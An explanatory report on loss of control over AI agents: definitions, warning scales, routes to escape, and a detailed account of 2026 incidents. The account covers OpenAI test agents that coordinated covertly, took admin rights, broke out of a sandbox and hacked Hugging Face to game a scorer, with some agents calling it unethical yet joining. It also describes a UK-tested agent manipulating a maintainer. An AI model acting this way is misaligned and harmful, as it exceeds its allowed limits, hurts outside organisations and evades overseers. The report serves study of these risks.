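# Loss of control over rogue AI systems, and why major powers share the concern

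## AI agents, model weights and who can switch them off

A rogue artificial intelligence (AI) system is one that acts against the intent of the people responsible for it. It need not be malicious or conscious. Loss of control means that those people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system, and it comes in degrees, from a program that takes some minutes to shut down to one that nobody can find. Researchers long discussed this possibility mostly as a future problem. Then, in the summer of 2026, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI reported that some of their models had got past security controls and attacked outside websites. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, describe alarm among researchers and government leaders at these incidents, and similar fears about Chinese models. Whether anyone could stop such a system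 depends first on what it consists of and where it runs.

### Models, weights and the chips that run them

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer sets the weights through training, in which computers repeatedly run the model on huge amounts of text and other data, compare its output with the desired output, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. The trained weights are stored in one or more files, which anyone with access can copy.

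The weights file does nothing by itself. To run a language model, a computer loads the weights into memory, converts text into numbers, and multiplies and adds those numbers with the weights to calculate a likely next fragment of a word. It adds the fragment to the text and repeats the process, and no step requires the developer's help or permission.

Running a model requires suitable hardware. Producing each new fragment of text involves billions of weights, so the weights have to sit in fast memory close to the processor. A weight usually takes up one or two bytes. A small model with 8 billion weights fills 8 to 16 gigabytes, which a good personal computer can hold. A model with a trillion weights, a size that some published models reach, fills 1,000 to 2,000 gigabytes. The specialised chips in AI data centres hold very roughly 80 to 300 gigabytes each and do thousands of multiplications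 at once, so one copy of the trillion-weight model needs about four to 25 of them, wired together.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and their developers mostly keep the sizes secret. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* that the best current models "require massive data centers just to run them", and that little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. This probably overstates what a single copy needs. Companies need whole data centres because millions of customers use their models at once, but by the arithmetic above, one copy of a very large model should fit on a few servers. Such servers still cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and are not found in homes.

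### From model to agent

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one, whereas a chatbot answers and waits for the next question. The model and tools are connected by an ordinary program, which engineers call a scaffold. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the nonprofit METR publishes its tests of AI agents, describes the scaffold as giving the model its tools and managing the loop between them.

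In rough outline, the scaffold starts the loop by sending the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model returns text that names an action, such as opening a file. The scaffold carries out the action and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message that the task is finished or somebody ends the program. The scaffold can therefore run on a laptop while the weights are in a data centre on another continent, and shutting down or disconnecting either one stops the agent.

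### Three parties that can stop a system

Three parties can normally switch off an AI agent: the developer of the model, the owner of the computers it runs on, and the state with authority over both.

In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) describes an AI agent that began deleting Summer Yue's emails in bulk, although Yue, whose job at Meta is to make AI agents behave, had instructed it not to act without her approval. It ignored her repeated commands to stop, until she did what Krueger calls the digital equivalent of pulling the plug. Krueger, who campaigns for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, presents the case as proof that rogue AI has arrived. The case does support a narrower point, which is that a typed command to stop is just another input to the model and works only if the model's next output complies, whereas shutting down the machine running the agent works whatever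 the model outputs.

Suppose that the scaffold ran on Yue's own computer and sent its requests to a model in a company's data centre, which is a common arrangement. As the owner of the computer, Yue could end the program, disconnect the machine or cut its power. Nothing would then carry out the model's output, and the remaining emails would be safe. Whoever owns the data centre has the same power over the servers at the other end, although shutting them down would also cut off other customers. (The email provider could lock the mailbox. That would limit the damage, but the agent would still be running.)

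The developer controls an agent through its access to the model. Each request from the scaffold carries a key that belongs to a customer's account, and if the developer cancels the key, the agent's next step fails. The developer can also withdraw the model from everyone or restrict it from the start. Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, available only to selected organisations for defensive work. The developer can also pause the training of models still in development. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened security and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

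Where the law allows, a state can order a developer to cancel an agent's account or a data centre to shut down a server, and it can send police to seize the computer. It could use these powers to stop an agent that was attacking a hospital, for example. But legal orders take time and apply only within the state's jurisdiction. Governments can also intervene earlier, by controlling where models go. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce announced plans to ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and that the draft could also limit the deployment of "world-leading" language models abroad. Such a rule can keep a model from leaving the country, but it can't stop a copy that is already running elsewhere.

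### How a developer loses its switch

The developer's power to cancel a key depends on the weights existing only on computers that it controls or rents. Many developers deliberately give up that control by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer then has no account to close and no record of use to inspect. *Beyond the binary*, a policy report from the European think tank CFG, says that such models "cannot be contained" once released, and that others can train them further to get round the developer's safeguards. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

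Every copy of an open-weight model runs on a computer that somebody owns, in a territory that some state governs. But the owner may be the person misusing the model and have no wish to switch it off, and a state has to find the computer before it can act. Researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*, Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, describes China's open-weight models as "running well beyond anyone's oversight". Taken literally, that is an overstatement, but the International AI Safety Report 2026 did judge misuse of open-weight models particularly hard to prevent and to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends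 Solutions*.

How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) puts them less than a year behind the leading closed models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) reports that most of China's leading AI companies release their best models for anyone to download, and that across dozens of tests the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. If that pattern holds, abilities now found only in closed models will appear within a year or so in models that no company can withdraw.

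The pattern may be changing. Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without the weights, and Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Developers who release open weights have to take precautions beforehand, because they cannot recall the weights afterwards.

Weights can also leave without the developer's consent. Intruders commonly exploit a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that allows actions the system's owner did not intend, or use a stolen credential. A credential is a password, key or other token that proves a user's identity to a computer. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing security reviews, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remain vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that the Rand Corporation, a research institute, had made the assessments without access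 to its systems. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), which relays both the report and the reply, does not specify whether the weights are at risk, so the story is weak evidence on that point.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, is a partial substitute for stealing the stronger model's weights. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had sent millions of queries to its Claude model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Distillation doesn't transfer the weights, but it produces a model that has some of the same abilities and that the original developer cannot control.

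An agent could also arrange its own move, and this possibility gives the subject its urgency. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes in Gulf News how an AI system might approach a company that rents out computing power and start running there. Aguirre argues that nobody would turn it off, because either the system would be paying its own bills or the people paying would not know it was there. Researchers test for a closely related ability called autonomous replication, which means setting up working copies on other machines without human help. In Aguirre's scenario, the developer can no longer switch the system off, and the company that owns the machines can but doesn't know that it should. Governments may also be unable to reach the system. Thickstun considers the whole scenario unrealistic with present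 hardware, but grants that a model able to copy itself might reappear in Russia each time someone shut it down elsewhere.

Security engineers already have words for software that is present on many machines at once. A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. A botnet is a network of compromised machines under one controller, although reporters covering AI sometimes use the word loosely for a group of cooperating agents.

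### What agents can do at the end of 2026

The question of who can switch off AI agents matters more now that agents can complete some long tasks on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks from the company's staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October; for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Results vary widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may come from a change in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Agents are reliable only on much shorter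 tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from the companies' data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. An agent that tries the same break-in on thousands of machines can still succeed if most attempts fail, but reliability matters more for one that has to stay hidden for months. METR's update of November 2026 found continued exponential improvement in some abilities, with coding well ahead of work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

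## What it means to lose control of an AI system

The AI agents that attacked outside websites in the summer of 2026 ran on computers that their developers or testers could switch off. Whether those people had lost control of the agents depends partly on what "loss of control" means. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) apply the term to these events without hesitation. In February 2026, before these attacks, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) had called loss of control a "hypothetical state" in *AI Loss of Control Risk* and had written that hard evidence of AI's potential for it did not yet exist.

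The two usages refer to different things. One is an event, in which an agent goes past a limit that somebody set for it. The other is a condition, in which people can no longer bring the system back. (People also quarrel over "rogue": the security expert Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent in the Hugging Face attack had not really run amok.)

### Definitions of the condition and of the event

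The strictest definition comes from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. If even one person can still shut the systems down, the definition isn't met. The definition doesn't require harm, so it would also cover a harmless system that nobody could find, although the report is plainly concerned with more serious cases.

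The same report distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, the system behaves in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. Passive loss of control can happen without any resistance from the system, when people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust them or because competitors are doing it, and the decisions eventually become too complex or opaque for anyone to check.

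The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which guides developers in complying with the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks they must assess. The code describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The word "reliably" makes this definition much wider than the International AI Safety Report's. Under the code's definition, humans would arguably have lost control of a model that followed instructions nine times out of ten, even if cutting the power always worked.

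Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, define loss of control as a system departing so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. This definition also requires a departure from limits and an outcome that somebody did not want.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) instead defines loss of control from the developer's perspective, as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The definition builds on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between four kinds of control. Under explicit control, the system follows orders literally. Under implicit control, it applies common sense to them, and under intention-based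 control, it works out what the person probably wants. Under delegated control, it acts without orders, on its own estimate of what people would approve. Uuk and colleagues count only failures of implicit and intention-based control as loss of control, because literal obedience is itself unsafe and full delegation already leaves the decisions to the system.

Almost every agent surprises its developers sometimes, so this definition is easy to meet. The study then narrows its subject to power-seeking systems, which gather resources and resist interference because doing so helps with almost any goal. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experiments on this narrower subject, using models available up to mid-2025, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability.

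In October 2026 three US agencies, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which uses "super intelligence" where most people write AI. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator imposed to define the task or to ensure human oversight. The limits may be implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A "near-miss" is an occurrence that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

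The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, has an even broader definition. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarize it, a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs whenever an AI system behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this includes a chatbot that answers in French when the user asked for English, unless the bill's closing words about harm to humanity apply to every behavior it lists.

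None of these definitions requires the system to intend anything, which is sensible because intent is very hard to establish. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, argues that incident records should separate observed behaviour from researchers' hypotheses about an agent's intent, since an agent's fluent account of its own conduct can't replace logs of what it did. Harm matters more in some other schemes. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, reserves "AI incident" for events that caused harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". IST's definition and the International AI Safety Report's come closest to requiring irreversibility, but somebody else may be able to reverse an outcome that the operator can't, and "no clear path" to regaining control is weaker than "no path". The EU code requires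 only the absence of reliable control, and a US control incident can occur even if the operator stops the agent a second later.

### IST's warning levels

IST also publishes a scale for judging how close the danger is. It adapts a Cold War intelligence method in which analysts listed the preparations an enemy would make before an attack and then watched for them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call each item on such a list an indicator, and each documented sighting of one an indication. Their seven indicators are scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend), manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation) and gradual drift in behaviour.

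| Level | Signs that IST associates with it |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across several deployments; two or more indicators in the same system; sporadic anomalies becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
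| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; or a system that has operated autonomously towards the wrong goals, with cascading effects |

Most of the scale therefore concerns warning signs. Only Level 5 clearly matches IST's own definition of loss of control.

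In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's (IST) *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed that summer's incidents at Level 2 because the behaviour had reached real systems and the cases converged on one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. That rating looks low against the published table, which lists three indicators in a single case under Level 4. IST itself identified three indicators (resource acquisition, deception and manipulation) in one of the cases, in which an agent being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

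IST could answer that Level 4 requires the main signs to occur together, which the table's punctuation allows, and that the UK institute found no resulting harm. That answer is weaker against a Level 3 rating, which seems to require only two indicators in the same system, so Level 3 is probably the more natural rating for the British case. Even careful users of the scale could differ by a level or two, and a government that tied emergency powers to a particular level would need tighter wording.

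### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

Another approach sorts events by what the system did. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. On 9 October 2026, Sourbut judged that the first two had already happened and the other two were still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's computers, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do this every day. Sourbut puts the worldwide cost of such attacks at trillions of dollars a year but considers the problem largely manageable, because much of defence is finding weaknesses as soon as attackers do and repairing them. The 2026 cases were unusual because no person had told the agents to attack those targets.

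Breaking out means reaching beyond a sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain the agent, while still running on the developer's computers. An agent can break in without breaking out. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* notes that, of the incidents public by early August, only the Hugging Face attack involved breaking out. In the other cases the agents already had internet access, which the testers had given them by mistake or, in the British tests, on purpose. An agent can also break out without attacking anybody. IST describes an OpenAI model that spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so that it could post its work on a public site, although its instructions were to post only to an internal channel.

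After a break-out, the weights are still where the developer put them, so the developer can stop the agent by ending the run. After a full escape, this no longer works, because the system runs on computers that the developer does not control and cannot switch off. The US agencies advise developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. A break-out could become a full escape through these channels.

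In security work, an insider is someone whom an organisation trusts with access, such as an administrator who can read every employee's files. In insider infiltration by an AI, an agent would use such access against the organisation, for example by weakening the monitoring software it was assigned to maintain. The model's weights would never leave the organisation's computers, so a company that guarded only against escape would miss it.

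### Misuse, theft, malfunction and open release

Several other problems resemble loss of control. In misuse, a person directs the system to do harm and it complies. The US agencies use the word "uninstructed" to distinguish loss of control from misuse, and they apply it strictly. If an attacker hides commands in a web page that an agent reads, the agent may stop obeying its operator, but the agencies regard its actions as instructed because an adversary directed them. They take the same view of a model in which someone has planted a hidden trigger during training. They do not treat the resulting actions in either case as the primary cause of a control incident.

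Not everyone distinguishes so sharply between misuse and loss of control. In a 2025 paper on AI and national security, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include an individual deliberately releasing a powerful system among the routes to loss of control. The disagreement seems small, because releasing the system is misuse, and loss of control follows if the person who released it can't call it back.

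When someone steals a model's weights, the developer loses exclusive possession of the model, but the thief may control the stolen copy perfectly well. Open-weight release has much the same effect, except that the developer gives the model away lawfully and on purpose. Anyone who calls these losses of control needs to specify whose control they mean, because in both cases the developer loses control of the copy, while whoever runs it has as much control as the developer ever had.

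Ordinary malfunctions are harder to distinguish from control incidents. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread a name has malfunctioned, whereas one that disables a safeguard against deleting folders so that it can finish its task has caused a control incident. Many real cases will fall between these two, and how the US definition classifies them depends on the meaning of "significant".

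Control also differs from alignment, which means that a system pursues the objectives its developers intend. As Uuk and colleagues explain, a fully aligned system would remain controllable, but a misaligned one can also remain under control if the safeguards around it hold. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes an old disagreement about whether to rely more on alignment or control. Safeguards depend on somebody noticing what the agent does. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that people can't contain or control what they can't see, and that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

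### Out of a developer's control, or out of every state's reach

All these definitions concern whether the people who run or develop a system can control it. Governments also care whether any state can exercise authority over those people, and either kind of control can exist without the other.

In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents went well past their limits, but governance did not fail in the same way. OpenAI is an American company with known offices and staff. Within weeks, a congressional subcommittee asked it for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general instructed it to preserve its records. If the company had refused to stop the agents, the authorities would have known whom to compel.

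Suppose that a criminal group runs an open-weight model on rented servers in 30 countries, under false names, and moves it whenever one server goes down. The model does exactly what the group tells it to do. If the group always moves it before the police identify the server, no state can switch the system off, yet the system still counts as under control by any definition based on whether some person controls it. The problem is milder if a government shelters the group or runs the system itself, because that government could stop the system but chooses not to.

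The remedies differ too. Better training and monitoring can help a developer whose agent ignores instructions, but they do nothing about a system whose operator is satisfied with it. The tools for dealing with such a system are police work, pressure on the companies that rent out computing power, and diplomacy. A system that had escaped its developer and obeyed nobody would present both problems.

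### Four invented cases

The definitions are easiest to compare using specific hypothetical cases. In the first, an agent breaks out of its sandbox during a test, enters another company's server and runs there for less than an hour before an engineer stops it. In the second, a hobbyist sets up an open-weight agent to buy and sell small items online and forgets about it, and it keeps trading for two years. In the third, a criminal releases an AI-driven worm to steal passwords from one bank, but the worm spreads to other banks and does not respond to the command to stop. In the fourth, a thief copies a company's model and uses it to write fraudulent emails, and the copy follows the thief's instructions.

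| Definition | Stopped within an hour | Forgotten agent | Disobedient worm | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | No | No | Yes, if nobody else has a clear way to stop it | No |
| EU code of practice | Borderline | No | Yes | No |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Uuk and colleagues | Yes, for that hour | Only if read literally | Yes | Only if read literally |
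| NIST, NSA and CISA | Yes | No | Yes, once it exceeds its orders | No |

The definitions disagree most about the agent that an engineer stopped within an hour. The US agencies would clearly count this as a control incident, but under the International AI Safety Report's definition, control was never lost, because the engineer was able to stop the agent. IST would treat the case as evidence for Level 2 or higher on its scale, but not as a loss of control. The agent could still do permanent damage in that hour. If it had published a hospital's patient records, stopping it would restore control, but the records would remain public.

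No definition fits the forgotten agent well. It has broken no rule, and the hobbyist could shut it down in a minute. The definition by Uuk and colleagues would cover it only in the trivial sense that the original developer can't steer a downloaded model. But nobody is watching it, so nobody responsible would notice if it began to do harm. This is a small case of passive loss of control, although the International AI Safety Report applies that idea to far more important decisions. Definitions based only on whether someone *could* stop a system miss the possibility that nobody knows there is anything to stop.

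The definitions would no longer agree about the worm if the criminal had told it to spread everywhere and never built in a way to stop it. The worm would then be doing what its maker ordered, so there would be no uninstructed action for the US agencies to record and none of the departure from authorised limits that IST's definition requires. The EU code's definition would still apply if nobody could shut the worm down, and the International AI Safety Report's would still apply if defenders had no clear way to remove it. These two definitions seem better for judging danger to outsiders, because a bank under attack is no safer when the worm is obeying its maker.

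The stolen model is a case of misuse following theft. It counts as loss of control on a literal reading of Uuk and colleagues, because the developer can no longer steer it, but their study is about systems that resist people, and this one doesn't. It has also escaped governance if the police can't find the thief.

### Control by degrees, and losses that cannot be undone

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI holds that control is a matter of degree, and there are good reasons to agree. Yampolskiy's argument, as Uuk and colleagues present it, implies that nobody fully controls a system with any autonomy, because people can't reliably control actions that they can't predict. Even a strictly obedient system can't fully comply with the order "disobey my orders". Developers also give up some control when they let an agent interpret requests sensibly so that it makes fewer mistakes by taking them too literally.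 If anything less than complete control counted as loss of control, every company that sells AI agents would have lost control long ago, and the phrase would be useless for identifying emergencies.

In a 2025 review that Uuk and colleagues summarise, Stix and colleagues rate loss-of-control scenarios by severity, meaning how many people are affected and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how difficult the consequences are to interrupt. "Deviation" is low on both. "Bounded" loss of control is severe but people can interrupt it, and "strict" loss of control is severe and hard to interrupt. None of the three categories covers a system that does little harm but that nobody can get rid of. This is an awkward omission because a successful full escape might look like that for its first few months.

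The reply to Achiam's view is that some losses can't be reversed, however gradually they happen. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, warned the next day of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, 2026) reports his concern that AI systems could soon automate AI research and improve very quickly, while their training may reward them for undermining human control and hiding it. This is a forecast, and Christiano describes the evidence for such an acceleration as uncertain, but a gradual loss could be irreversible even if the forecast is wrong. In a 2019 essay, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also discuss, Christiano described one catastrophe that arrives as a sudden breakdown and another that unfolds slowly,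 as people become unable to compete with AI systems. In the slow version, people lose control by degrees until they can no longer recover.

Even if Achiam is right about how control weakens, that doesn't settle whether people can regain it. IST's scale combines the two ideas, with graded levels and a threshold above which operators can't restore a system to a safe state without destructive measures. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes scenarios in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". Gruetzemacher argues that where it is impossible, spending is useful only beforehand, to limit what an AI system could attack.

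During an emergency, it may be hard to tell whether recovery is extremely costly or impossible, because the answer depends partly on how much disruption people are willing to accept. If the only sure way to remove a system were to disconnect a country's banks and hospitals for a week, an engineer might call recovery extremely costly, and a government might treat it as impossible.

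## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems

OpenAI could have switched off the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 at any time, but it did not discover that they were its own until nine days after the first break-in. The main accounts of the attack are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with a longer technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety.

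### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. OpenAI had left off some safeguards it applies to its commercial models to measure the most the models could do.

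Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. The test's designers estimate that the specified vulnerability is useless in 30 to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI reports that its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 tasks, or 22%. Both figures can be right if models sometimes found the correct answer without using the specified vulnerability. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

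Agents had begun leaving each other notes well before this test. According to OpenAI's technical report, during a training run on 12 May an agent left a message in a shared internal service asking other agents to upload a file it lacked. By 26 May agents were using the service both as a message board and as an unauthorised way onto the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents taking the ExploitGym test. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that nobody needed to stop it.

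A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service, and responders found that agents had obtained administrator rights over it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The company says the people leading the response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the experiment had used this new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6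 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

The agents needed none of this to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags, and OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted them. But agents had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI's version did not include. One agent with an unusually large computing budget gave the others hundreds of assignments, and some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but might produce useful information for the rest.

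This search led to the attack. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the public internet, and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July agents extracted confidential data from one of Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. By then roughly 700 agents had joined the attack, and about 60% of the board's traffic was about it.

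Hugging Face and the outside investigators differ somewhat on the motive. In a technical timeline that the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company concludes that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. Their explanation is probably better, because they could examine the reasoning that the agents wrote down while working, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the agents' actions. On both accounts the agents wanted a better test result, but nothing in the attack could have improved it.

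Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, and then took part. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined, although some may have done so only briefly. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical. We won't", and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

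At about 01:30 GMT on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Discovery and damage

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, partly with AI-assisted monitoring, and announced it on 16 July. It could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose agents they were or which model they used. It reported the attack to the police. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers.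 *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that an American company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against an American model.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's own agents were still breaking into its internal systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a cluster of linked research servers. This time a security alert led to a full investigation. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

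OpenAI needed more than a week after the discovery to find and shut down every running version of the model family, even though the models ran on its own computers, where it had full authority and nobody was hiding anything from it. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the research model and its close relatives had stopped, but they later found one more version still running, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

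The agents had gained far more access than they used. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials for several of its internal services and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, which never went into use. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, whose names suggest they were related to the test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found no tampering with the public models its users download. An intruder with the same access and a different goal could have done much more harm.

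### How far to trust the outside investigation

METR's involvement makes this the best-documented of the incidents, but its investigators worked under severe limits, most of which they describe themselves. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, extended from two. OpenAI restricted the study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and how well the company had handled its investigation. METR's investigation therefore did not cover most of what a court would want to know about negligence.

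OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redaction, though they stand by their substantive findings.

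The limitation that is hardest to assess is that the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The records included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and no team could have read them in six days. The investigators caught the model making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was summarising. In one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. They found no sign that the model lied, but say they might have missed it.

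These problems affect some findings more than others. The figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages come largely from simple searches of the records. The investigators also traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. The number of attackers probably depends more on how the AI sorted the transcripts, and the account of motives depends on it most. Hugging Face's logs independently confirm that the break-in happened and roughly how it unfolded.

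### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April, and affected three organisations. Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500, but this doesn't measure how often a model attacks a real target it can reach, because the total covers every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did.

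All three incidents occurred in exercises involving Irregular, a company that builds security tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access and was instructed to break into a fictional target. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

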